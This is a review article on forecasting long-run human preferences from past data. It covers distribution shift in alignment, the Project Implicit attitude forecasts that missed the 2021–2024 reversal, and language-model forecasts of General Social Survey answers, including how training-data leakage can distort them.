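# Forecasting long-run human preferences with models learned from past data

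## Forecasting preferences and the ways the data can shift

A preference forecast uses earlier data to predict what a person or population will favour at a later date. Pollsters have long made such forecasts by extending trends in survey answers. Researchers now also use machine learning models, which learn patterns from surveys, recorded choices or old texts and extrapolate them beyond the period the data cover. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on what they predict and on which patterns still hold at the later date.

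### What is forecast

The most convenient target is a stated attitude, meaning a person's answer to a survey question. A survey institute can put the same question to a new sample ten years later and score the forecast against the result. Some attitudes last longer than others, so ten years is a short horizon for some targets and too long for others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, long-standing commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. Hunger can alter a want within hours, while in the research the paper reviews, abstract values persist over long periods and shift as newer generations replace older ones.

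Choices are what people do when they buy, vote or click. Economists infer "revealed preferences" from them, and much of preference learning in AI makes the same inference. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual model, in which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Choice is random at β = 0 and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows. Choices can therefore change over the years even if the utilities don't, because people have learned more about the consequences or become more careful. A model may forecast choices accurately for a decade without having separated people's preferences from their knowledge and care.

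Life outcomes are even further removed from preferences. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school suspensions, household income and height. Many of these depend partly on what a person wants, but also on other people's decisions, money and luck, so a poor forecast of them is only weak evidence that preferences are hard to forecast.

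The hardest target to forecast is the values that people would hold later, which can mean two things. One is the opinions people will actually hold, and a forecast of these can eventually be checked. The other is what people would want under idealised conditions, as in the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The article rejects predicted future opinion as a guide for a very powerful AI system, partly because the system would itself affect what a civilisation thinks a thousand years on. No later survey can score a forecast of idealised values, so tests against real data bear only on forecasts of actual opinion.

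### Why alignment needs such forecasts

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. In its most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs. Developers fit a "reward model" to the comparisons and then train the AI system to score well on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that this signal does not update after collection, so the system optimises for a fixed snapshot while its users and their world change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that if the way a person makes decisions shifts, a model trained on static data may fail on that person's later decisions. Judgments can also change sooner. Raters judge an answer at the time of the conversation, but *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that they might judge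 it differently after acting on it and seeing the outcome. Anyone who deploys such a system for years is implicitly forecasting that the old comparisons will still hold.

Ambitious value learning needs a forecast that reaches much further. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as a proposal in which an AI system learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, and then pursues it more capably than humans could. The utility function has to stay accurate far from the training data. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* mentions population ethics, which creatures matter, and technologies that nobody has foreseen. The definition assumes unlimited data and computation, which sets distribution shift aside as a practical problem. A commenter on the essay objected that the problem remains even under that assumption, since a person with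 different life experiences ends up with different values. The reply was that one could start from the person as they are today, but that if the objection holds in general, it rules out any framework in which an AI system optimises an expected utility. Narrow value learning needs only much shorter forecasts, because the system learns someone's current subgoals, such as an appointment on Tuesday, and can keep asking as circumstances change.

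### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x stand for a person and a situation, including the question asked, and y for the answer. The distribution of the data then factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. P(x) describes which people and situations occur, and how often. P(y|x) is the chance of each answer from a particular kind of person in a particular situation. A change in P(x) is called covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) is called concept shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also uses these standard terms.

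Covariate shift and concept shift need different repairs. Under covariate shift, a model that has learned P(y|x) correctly stays correct for each kind of person, so the forecaster needs only the new mix of people. Under concept shift, the learned relation is out of date. The forecaster can detect this only by collecting new answers about people's preferences, because new data on their ages and locations won't show it.

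### Where shifts come from

New situations are the most familiar source of shift, and RLHF itself creates them. A reward model learns from the outputs of an early version of the AI system, and training then changes what the system writes. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reward model gradually loses its ability to tell the new responses apart. This can happen even if people's standards stay the same.

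A population's average can also change because older generations leave it and younger ones enter, a process known as cohort replacement. Suppose that an older group makes up 60% of the population and supports some policy at a rate of 30%, while a younger group makes up 40% and supports it at 70%. Total support is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%.

Some decades later the shares have swapped, and support is

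0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%.

A majority can form without anyone changing their mind when only P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional* (2021) lists this pattern separately as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their weights change.

Support can also reach the same total because people change their minds. If the groups keep their original shares and each becomes 8 points more favourable, their rates rise to 38% and 78%. Support again comes to 54%, but now P(y|x) has moved and P(x) has not. A forecaster who sees only the total cannot distinguish the two cases, although support can develop differently in each. Replacement alone can raise support only to 70%, when the older group has gone, unless the next generation differs again, whereas persuasion can raise it further.

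Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what x contains. If x omits generation, the answer for "an adult" drifts from 46% to 54%, which looks like concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts it with image recognition, where human labels stay consistent from one image to the next. Survey data are also tabular and leave out many variables. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents give extra weight to novelty and the approval of peers, and that older adults turn towards close relationships. Such changes count as concept shift if x leaves out age, but as covariate shift if x includes it. The TableShift benchmark includes metrics for each type of shift, with the warning that they cannot show directly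 which type caused a model's performance to change.

A change in survey methods can look like a change in preferences. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment when it was described by survival rates rather than mortality rates, although the probabilities were identical. The wording and order of survey questions also affect answers systematically. If an institute rewords a question between two waves, the answers may jump even though opinion has not changed, and a model that does not include the wording as an input will treat the jump as part of a trend.

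Some options did not exist when the old data were collected, so a survey from 1985 has no answers about AI companions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift does not work in such cases. It compares the old and the new P(y|x) at the same x. Where the old data give x no probability, they are consistent with any value of the old P(y|x), so the measured difference is arbitrary. Their remedy uses optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total distance. It pairs new cases mostly with nearby old ones, and the average difference in answers across the pairs is the measure of concept shift. This quantity is well defined, but it depends on how the analyst defines distance, so someone has to decide beforehand whether an AI companion is closer to a diary, a pet or a friend.

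New technology can also make a shift abrupt. Tomašev and colleagues simulate social conditions that drift in small steps, as when a population ages, but also undergo rare, much larger shocks, such as a technological breakthrough. A trend line fitted to years of drift would not predict such a shock.

The model itself can cause preferences to shift. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had talked with a language model reported value priorities tilted towards personal focus, though the tilt had faded by the next phase of the study. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this feedback by letting an AI system's actions change the reward function of the human it serves.

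### Testing a forecast over time

A temporal holdout trains a model only on data from before a cutoff date and scores it on data from after that date. Machine learning more often uses a random split, which assigns records to the training set or the test set at random. A random split does not test a forecast over time, because both sets contain records from every period. In the cohort example, if the surveys at the two dates are equally large, pooled support is 50%. A random split leaves support at about 50% in both sets, so a model that predicts 50% for everyone gets the average right. With the cutoff between the two surveys, the same method predicts 46% and misses the later average by 8 points.

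Studies that follow people for years can blur the difference. Cantrell and colleagues predicted outcomes at age 15 from information gathered between birth and age 9, so each prediction reaches six years ahead. But they tested the predictions by dividing the families into folds, training on some and scoring on the rest, and all the children were born between 1998 and 2000. The training set therefore included the age-15 outcomes of other children of the same generation, which a forecaster working when these children were nine would not have had.

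A model's score should also be compared with the score of a simple forecast. One such forecast is persistence, which predicts that the last observed value will continue, for example that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. Meteorologists call a complex model's advantage over a simple reference "skill". Cantrell and colleagues borrow the term, although their reference is a regression on a single input. In the cohort example, persistence predicts 46%, and a model that tracks the mix of generations could be 8 percentage points closer. When an attitude barely changes, persistence is almost right, so a model can be very accurate and still have no skill.

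The error that remains has two components. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, apply a well-known decomposition to forecasts of life outcomes. With f(x) for the model's prediction and E[y|x] for the true average among people who share the same x, it reads

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[Var(y|x)] + E[(f(x) − E[y|x])²].

The term E[Var(y|x)] is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with the same inputs. It would remain even with the best possible model built from those inputs. Events after the last measurement contribute to it, and so do traits that went unrecorded or were recorded too coarsely. The remaining term is learning error, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one. It can come from too few training examples or from a model with too little capacity to fit the pattern.

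In the cohort example, if support is scored as 1 and opposition as 0, the best prediction at the earlier date without generation among the inputs is 0.46, and the irreducible error is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.248. Including generation lowers the irreducible error to 0.21, because it is 0.3 × 0.7 in both groups. Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this point in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and conclude that nobody can know when all the avoidable error has gone. They add that the horizon matters, since a person's next vote is easier to predict than their vote three elections away.

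If the prediction of 0.46 is still used at the later date, when actual support is 0.54, irreducible error is still about 0.248 and the shift adds (0.54 − 0.46)² = 0.0064, which raises the total error by less than 3%. A score computed over individuals therefore barely changes even when the forecast gets the majority wrong, so a test of population forecasts also has to compare the predicted and actual averages. The formula counts the extra 0.0064 as learning error, but a larger survey at the earlier date would not have removed it. Yan and Rahal's finer decomposition assumes that no distribution shift occurs.

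## Attitude forecasts for 2021 to 2024 and what happened

Project Implicit is a website where volunteers test their own attitudes to social groups. It has monthly American data from 2007 onward, so researchers can publish a forecast and later score it on the same measure. In 2019 the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji used the data from 2007 to 2016 to forecast that implicit bias against gay people would reach neutrality between 2025 and 2045. They have since compared forecasts with outcomes twice, and found that the forecasts for 2017 to 2020 were mostly right about the direction of change but those for 2021 to 2024 were wrong about it.

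The site measures each attitude explicitly and implicitly. For the explicit measure, people rate their preference between two groups from −3 to +3, where zero means no preference and positive numbers mean a preference for the group that society tends to favour, such as straight over gay people. The implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort pictures and words with two keys. One block assigns straight people and good words to one key, and gay people and bad words to the other. Another block reverses the pairing. The test score, D, is the difference in average response time between the two blocks divided by the standard deviation of the response times. Measuring six topics (sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight) both ways gives twelve monthly series.

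### How the model extrapolates

The forecasts come from autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models, which predict a series only from its own past. Differencing first replaces y_t, the average bias in month t, with the monthly change, y_t − y_{t−1}, so that a steady trend becomes a constant. Autoregressive terms then carry forward part of earlier changes, and moving-average terms carry forward part of earlier forecast errors. Seasonal terms do the same with changes and errors from twelve or twenty-four months earlier, because bias tends to rise in winter. Some models also include a drift, a fixed amount c added every month. An automated routine chooses the number of terms.

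For implicit sexuality bias from 2007 to 2020, Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, arrived at a model with one difference, two moving-average terms, two seasonal terms and a drift. Leaving out the seasonal terms, it reads

y_t = y_{t−1} + c + ε_t + θ₁ε_{t−1} + θ₂ε_{t−2},

where ε_t is the unpredictable part of month t. The best guess for every future ε is zero, so after two months the forecast becomes a straight line that moves by c each month. The bias had fallen by 0.22 points in 168 months, or about 0.0013 a month, and the model continued the fall at roughly that pace. A once-differenced model without drift levels off instead and soon resembles a persistence forecast. Neither version contains any information about elections, laws or epidemics.

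The 80% forecast interval is the central value plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 1.96. Differencing makes the interval widen with the horizon, because each month's surprise carries into every later month. In the simplest case, where each month equals the last one plus a surprise, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of months, so it is about seven times as large four years ahead as one month ahead.

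The mix of visitors to the site also changes, so each year's sample is reweighted by gender, race, education, age and politics. Suppose liberals make up 60% of visitors over the whole period, but 65% in one year and 55% in another. Each liberal then counts for 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92, in the first of those years and 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, in the second. Raking repeats such adjustments across the characteristics until the shares match their targets. This removes covariate shift in the five characteristics. Any remaining change is either concept shift relative to those characteristics or a change in something the weights leave out. The targets are the average shares among visitors to the site, which differ from those in the American population.

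### The first test, 2017 to 2020

Models fitted to data from 2007–2016 correctly forecast the direction of change in bias for eleven of the twelve series. The exception was explicit age bias, which rose by 0.01 points instead of falling by 0.01. Most of the other errors were underestimates of how fast bias would fall. Explicit race bias, for example, fell by 0.13 points, against a forecast of 0.09. Implicit sexuality bias fell by 0.04 points, as forecast.

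In four of the implicit series (race, skin tone, disability and body weight), bias rose by 0.03 to 0.05 points at various times between 2015 and 2017, then returned to its earlier path after about a year. Charlesworth and Banaji suggested that Donald Trump's campaign might have contributed, since the rise in implicit race bias was about four times as large among conservatives as among liberals. They interpreted the pattern as a kind of homeostasis, in which a shock shifts an attitude temporarily before the long-run trend resumes. Under that interpretation, a forecaster in early 2021 had good reason to extrapolate the long-run trends.

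### The second test, 2021 to 2024

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), a working paper still in draft, compares 2.5 million new responses from 2021 to 2024 with forecasts made from the data up to 2020. The model forecast a decline in all twelve series, in some cases of less than 0.01, but all twelve rose. The table compares the model's error at the end of 2024 with that of a persistence forecast, which here holds the model's own starting value constant. The errors are calculated from the rounded trend values in the draft.

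| Series | Forecast, start to end | Observed end | Persistence miss | Model miss | MASE | Months inside 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit sexuality | 0.10 to 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 63% |
| Implicit race | 0.23 to 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.54 | 83% |
| Implicit skin tone | 0.25 to 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 73% |
| Implicit age | 0.41 to 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.08 | 33% |
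| Implicit disability | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Implicit body weight | 0.46 to 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Explicit sexuality | 0.12 to −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Explicit race | −0.04 to −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 63% |
| Explicit skin tone | 0.04 to 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Explicit age | 0.35 to 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 100% |
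| Explicit disability | 0.32 to 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Explicit body weight | 0.60 to 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 92% |

By the end of 2024, the persistence forecast, which holds each series at its last known level, had been more accurate than the model's extrapolated trend in eight of the twelve series. The two forecasts tied to two decimals in the other four, where the model had predicted almost no change. For implicit sexuality bias, the model's error was three times as large as that of the persistence forecast.

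The rises were small. Explicit race bias rose by 0.03 points and explicit skin-tone bias by 0.05, on a scale that spans six points. Charlesworth and colleagues report these as increases of 79% and 108%, which are large because the starting values were close to zero. The site also changed its skin-tone test in 2023, which cut the sample for the old version. Implicit sexuality bias rose by only 0.01, whereas the model had forecast a fall of about 0.05, so most of the error came from the decline stopping rather than the increase.

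One of the forecasts scored in the draft was probably not the published one. The 2022 paper's central forecast for explicit sexuality bias did not reach neutrality within 200 years, but the draft's forecast crosses zero by the end of 2024. At least this model seems to have been refitted to the 2007–2020 data. The test is still a temporal holdout, but it is slightly weaker than checking forecasts that were already published.

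### What MASE and the intervals measure

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the model's average miss by the average miss of a naive forecast. Charlesworth and Banaji describe the naive forecast in two ways. In their main text it is a persistence forecast over the test period. The note to their accuracy table instead has it predict each month from the month before, within the training data:

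MASE = mean |y_t − ŷ_t| in the test period / mean |y_t − y_{t−1}| in the training period.

The note gives the usual definition of mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and the 2026 draft also describes a prediction of each month from the previous one. Under this definition, MASE divides the average error of a forecast that runs for up to 48 months by the typical one-month change before the forecast began. Whether MASE is above or below 1 therefore doesn't establish whether the model did better than persistence, which predicts no change. Explicit disability bias has a MASE of 0.58, which looks like a success, but persistence ended exactly on the observed value of 0.32 and the model ended 0.03 below it. Implicit age bias has the highest MASE, 2.08, although it rose by only 0.02, because it was already 0.02 above the forecast at the start.

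Charlesworth and colleagues say in their summary that MASE was generally above 1 and that most trends fell outside the 80% intervals. Their figures are more mixed. Six of the twelve series had a MASE above 1, compared with nine of twelve for 2017–2020, a period for which Charlesworth and Banaji judged the forecasts reasonably accurate. In eight of the twelve, at least 80% of the months fell inside the 80% interval. Averaged over all the series, the 80% intervals contained 82% of the months and the 95% intervals contained 97.5%, close to what well-calibrated intervals should contain.

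The central forecasts got the direction wrong, but many of the intervals still contained the observed values because they were wide enough to include a modest rise as well as the expected fall. Reading only the central line in 2021 would have been misleading, since the intervals showed that the data could not rule out a stall. Good average coverage is only weak evidence that the method is well calibrated. Neighbouring months resemble each other and the twelve series turned at around the same time, so the 576 monthly comparisons contain far fewer than 576 independent tests.

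### The refitted forecasts

Adding the new years to the training data made the forecast dates later and, in most cases, the ranges wider. In the forecast starting in January 2021, the central date for implicit sexuality bias to reach neutrality was October 2027, with a 95% range of 25 years, from July 2022 to July 2047. For the forecast starting in January 2025, the central date is September 2039, and the range is more than 47 years, from May 2029 to December 2076. The new central date is still within the 2025 to 2045 window forecast in 2019, so the oldest forecast has not failed yet. The refitted model still has a downward drift because its training data include fourteen years of decline and only four years without a decline.

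For other topics, the 95% interval now includes both falling and rising bias. In 2021, the interval for implicit skin-tone bias ran from neutrality in about 21 years to neutrality in about 82. It now runs from neutrality in 107 years to a doubling of the bias in 101. The number of series whose central forecast reaches neutrality within 200 years, or has already done so, has dropped from seven to three. The central forecast for when explicit disability bias reaches neutrality, by contrast, moved only from mid-2042 to early 2043.

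### When the trend turned, and among whom

Charlesworth and colleagues dated the reversals with a breakpoint analysis, which divides a series into segments and gives each its own slope. Five of the six implicit series have their last breakpoint between April and August 2020, and implicit age bias has one in December 2019. Explicit bias on race, skin tone, disability and body weight turned about a year later, between April and December 2021. The implicit and explicit sexuality series turned within a month of each other. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that implicit attitudes may be an early indicator of change. But this analysis was exploratory, and when Charlesworth and Banaji tested the 2007–2020 data, they found that neither measure consistently changed first.

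From June to December 2020, implicit race bias ran below the lower limit of its 80% interval, and Charlesworth and Banaji noted that this faster decline coincided with the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement. A forecaster working at the end of 2020 would have seen the decline speeding up. With four more years of data, the same months mark the start of a rise, though some of the later increase may be a rebound from an unusually low point.

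Young people led both the decline in bias and its reversal. Between 2007 and 2020, implicit sexuality bias fell by 90% among respondents under 20 and by 31% among those over 40. Between 2021 and 2024, it rose from 0.02 to 0.07 in the younger group and from 0.26 to 0.27 in the older one. On the explicit measure, the younger group went from a slight preference for gay people (−0.17) to almost none (−0.01). A forecaster who expected the whole population to follow the young would have predicted further decline with even more confidence than the ARIMA model.

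It is harder to tell whether young people changed their minds. Most of those under 20 in 2024 were in their early or mid teens in 2021, so the two groups are largely different people. Charlesworth and colleagues also grouped respondents by birth year and reached the same conclusions, which is evidence against cohort replacement as the main cause. But their youngest cohort includes everyone born after 1997 and gains new members every year.

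The average was nearly flat, but liberals and conservatives diverged. Implicit sexuality bias rose from 0.33 to 0.39 among conservatives and stayed at −0.04 among liberals, and the two sides also moved apart on the explicit measure. In a breakdown of young people by politics and gender, this implicit bias fell slightly among liberals and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 among conservatives. These figures are hard to reconcile with a rise of 0.05 among young people as a whole. Either young people who call themselves politically neutral, whom the breakdown omits, moved much further than both sides, or the weights missed a change in who was taking the test.

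### The sample and the rival explanations

Everyone in the data chose to visit the site or was sent there by an assignment. From 2007 to 2024, about 67% were women, 81% had a college education, 49% were liberal and 22% were conservative. Reweighting holds such proportions constant but cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a change in the kind of person who calls themselves liberal. The conclusions hold with and without weights, among people taking their first test, among visitors sent by a school or employer, and among those who came by word of mouth.

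Representative surveys also show acceptance of gay people falling. Gallup figures cited in The New Civil Rights Movement's *Anti-Gay Bias Surges ‘Sharply’* (2026) show that the share of Americans who find homosexuality morally acceptable fell from a record 71% in 2022 to 64% a year later, and the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, recorded a decline too. The Gallup peak comes about two years after the Project Implicit breakpoint, so the surveys support the reversal more strongly than they support its date. Bartle (2026), in *Stop panicking about homophobia*, argues that most claims of surging homophobia rest on misread data. His main example is a news story about young men, based on a survey of religion whose analyst told him that the apparent generational difference was almost certainly an artefact of method. His argument is a reason to check the youth reversal against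 other sources, though it does not refute the Project Implicit result, which uses different data.

Doubts about the IAT affect half of the series. An analysis of 109,000 sessions, described by Dolan (2026) in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world’s most widely used*, suggests that scores depend more on deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. If so, a change in how carefully people take the test could look like a change in attitude. But the explicit series also rose, and research covered by Dolan (2026) in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* found that self-reports predict behaviour far better. Unsafe Science's *When 0≠0* argues that an IAT score of zero need not mean a person is unbiased. This undermines the forecast dates of "neutrality" and the percentage changes, since both depend on where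 zero lies. It does not affect the forecast errors, which are differences between two scores.

Charlesworth and colleagues tested three possible causes of the rise in sexuality bias. States that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020 had higher bias, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the increase since 2021 was unrelated to the vote. Searches for "sexual grooming", a theme of anti-gay rhetoric, rose and fell together with explicit bias but did not consistently precede it. Bias against transgender people also rose and fell with bias against gay people, without preceding it. The researchers conclude that several upheavals combined to raise bias, including the pandemic, economic insecurity, disputed elections and hostile talk online, and that fear about the future turned into hostility towards other groups. They acknowledge that this explanation is post hoc and propose testing it by comparing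 places where the same events happened at different times.

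## Language models forecasting American survey answers

The ARIMA models behind the Project Implicit forecasts predicted each series from its own past values. A language model, trained to predict text, also holds information about what a survey question means and how it relates to other questions. Researchers have tested whether this information helps predict answers in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has recorded American attitudes since 1972.

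Most GSS questions appear in only one or two waves. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model to fill in the missing answers. The current version of the paper covers 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021, and reduces every answer to agreement or disagreement.

The model represents each answer by three lists of 50 numbers, called embeddings, for the question, the respondent and the year. Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, turns the question's wording into numbers, and a small trainable layer compresses them to 50. Alpaca itself stays fixed. The respondent and year embeddings start at random, and training adjusts them until people who answer alike lie close together, as do years with similar answers. The three lists form one vector x₀, which passes through layers of the form

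x_{l+1} = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l,

where W_l and b_l are learned and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The multiplication lets one feature change the effect of another, so a person's ideology can matter more for a vaccine question during a pandemic. The output is the probability that the person agrees, and a weighted average over respondents gives the national share.

### Filling gaps and forecasting

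Kim and Lee hid different parts of the data to test the model on different tasks. They scored its predictions of individual answers by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "agree" to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Answers hidden from the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Scattered individual answers | 0.868 |
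| Interpolation | A whole year, between years with known answers | 0.868 |
| Backcasting | A whole year, before the first known one | 0.842 |
| Forecasting | A whole year, after the last known one | 0.852 |
| Unasked question | Every answer to the question | 0.701 |

For national shares, the average error was 3.4 percentage points in interpolation, 4.6 in backcasting and 4.9 in forecasting. Predicting beyond the last known year was therefore about 1.5 points less accurate than filling a gap. Imputed shares were within 5 points of the true value 92% of the time, compared with only 17.5% for unasked questions, which had no history at all.

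The forecasting task is easier than a real forecast, though. If the answers to one question in 2018 are hidden, the model still trains on the same people's answers to other questions in 2018. A forecaster in 2010 would have had no answers from 2018. Because every GSS wave draws a new sample, a respondent's embedding can already reflect the year they answered, which may explain why the year embedding contributes so little. Shuffling the year embedding lowered the AUC only from 0.857 to 0.849, whereas shuffling the respondent embeddings lowered it to 0.720.

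The school busing example has the same limitation. After 1996, the GSS stopped asking about busing Black and white schoolchildren, and the model's estimate for 2019 closely matched a Gallup poll from that year. The model had no later answers about busing, but it did have data from respondents in 2018 and 2021.

Kim and Lee report that predicted and observed shares had a rank correlation of 0.97 even eight or more years beyond the known data. This correlation is a poor measure of how well the model predicts change, because it mostly compares questions with one another. A question with 90% agreement will usually still rank above one with 20% a decade later, so a forecast of no change, which their comparison does not include, would also score well. They did compare the model with regressions of each question's share on the year. The best of these had an average error of 3.0 points, against 3.8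 for the language-based model, but regression needs at least two known years, while the model could also predict questions with only one. For predictions at least three years from the nearest known data, the model's error was smaller, at 4.7 points against 5.4. For the most volatile questions, the two errors were almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.4 points.

### A forecast for 2024

A stricter test gives a model no data from respondents in the target year. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave language models only past national percentages. Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, a group that simulates how policies affect households, is the sole author of the February 2026 preprint. He did not preregister the study.

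His main example is the share of Americans who say that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all". He prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a social scientist in 2021 who predicts survey trends from historical data. He then listed the share in six years (11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021) and asked for a single number for 2024. In a separate prompt, he asked for a 90% interval.

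GPT-4o forecast 69%, with an interval from 66% to 72%, but the share in the 2024 survey was 54.7%. The other forecasts in the table are simple calculations from the six percentages in the prompt.

| Forecast for 2024 | Share | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 |
| Pace of 2018 to 2021 continues | 67% | 12.3 |
| Persistence | 62% | 7.3 |
| Straight line fitted to all six percentages | 60.6% | 5.9 |

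Persistence was about twice as accurate as GPT-4o, which had forecast that the rise would speed up, from 5 points in the previous three years to 7 points in the next three. GPT-4o's interval was also far too narrow. If the errors followed a normal distribution, an interval of 3 points on either side would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the forecast missed by nearly eight times that. GPT-4o also forecast 73% support for legal marijuana, with an interval from 70% to 76%. The outcome was 68.5%, again below the interval.

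### Sixteen questions over fourteen years

Ghenis also asked an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to predict the 2024 answers to sixteen questions from data up to 2010. The average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for persistence, which the preprint reports as a 1.44-fold improvement. The preprint also reports that the model got fifteen of the sixteen directions right, but two are marked wrong in its table. These were the share of Americans who call themselves liberal, which did not change, and opposition to the death penalty, which rose from 32% to 40% although the model had forecast a fall to 30%.

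On fourteen of the sixteen questions, the model's forecast was close to persistence, differing from the 2010 value by only two or three points. Support for abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%. The exceptions were marijuana and health spending, where it forecast rises of 12 and 20 points. These two questions account for nearly half of the total gain over persistence. On most of the others, the model gained a little by guessing the right direction but badly underestimated the size of the change.

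The sixteen results do not include the question on same-sex relations. That question is the extra entry in the preprint's list of variables, which has seventeen entries under a heading for sixteen.

Elsewhere, the preprint claims a much larger advantage of 2.2 times over time-series baselines. *Simulating Values*, a chapter of Ghenis's online book, reports the underlying results. GPT-4o predicted the 2024 answers to seventeen questions from data up to 2021, with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. The 2.2 figure is the advantage over the historical mean, which is a poor forecast for any attitude that has risen for decades. The advantage over linear extrapolation was 1.5 times.

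The chapter gives no error for persistence on these seventeen questions. The preprint lists the 2021 and 2024 values for six questions, including same-sex relations, and persistence would have missed those by 3.3 points on average. This leaves the model's skill over three years in doubt, but it does not prove that persistence was better, because the two sets of questions differ.

### How later data leak into a test

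Training-data leakage occurs when a model's training text includes information from after the supposed forecast date. A cutoff is easy to enforce for an ARIMA model, which uses only the numbers it is given, but a language model told that it is 2010 retains whatever it learned from later text. The training text of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ran to September 2021, so it covered eleven of the fourteen years the model was supposed to forecast, while the persistence forecast used only the 2010 value. The 1.44-fold gain therefore does not come from a fair fourteen-year test, and Ghenis acknowledges that these results may be contaminated.

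A model can benefit from its training data without having memorised survey results. For example, the data may include reports of states legalising marijuana after 2010, which indicate which way opinion went. There is some evidence that the older model did not simply reproduce GSS figures. By 2018, 56% of Americans thought the country spent too little on racial issues, yet the model forecast 37% for 2024. Its forecasts on abortion, premarital sex and the death penalty were also below the survey's 2018 levels.

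The GPT-4o test is less vulnerable to leakage because the model's training text ended in October 2023, and interviews for the 2024 survey ran from April to December 2024. However, the 2022 data came out in May 2023 and showed acceptance of same-sex relations at 61%. The training text may therefore have included a sign that the rise had stalled, even though the prompt stopped at 2021. This leakage should have helped the forecast, so the miss is harder to excuse.

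*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's reported training cutoff can differ from its effective one, so a survey published after the reported cutoff may still be in the training data. The paper's tests include a 2025 German election survey whose data became public a month before one of the models was released. For that model, only an American health survey published after the model's release was certain to be absent from the training data. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used survey data published seven months before the cutoff of the model they tested. They thought it unlikely that the model had seen results for the specific groups they studied, but could not rule it out because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

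Researchers can also look for signs of memorisation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses models that may have encountered a published climate survey. The study checks for memorisation by removing or altering information in the prompt, on the assumption that a model that had memorised the results would reproduce each country's figure almost exactly. Such tests can expose verbatim recall, but general knowledge of how events turned out is harder to detect.

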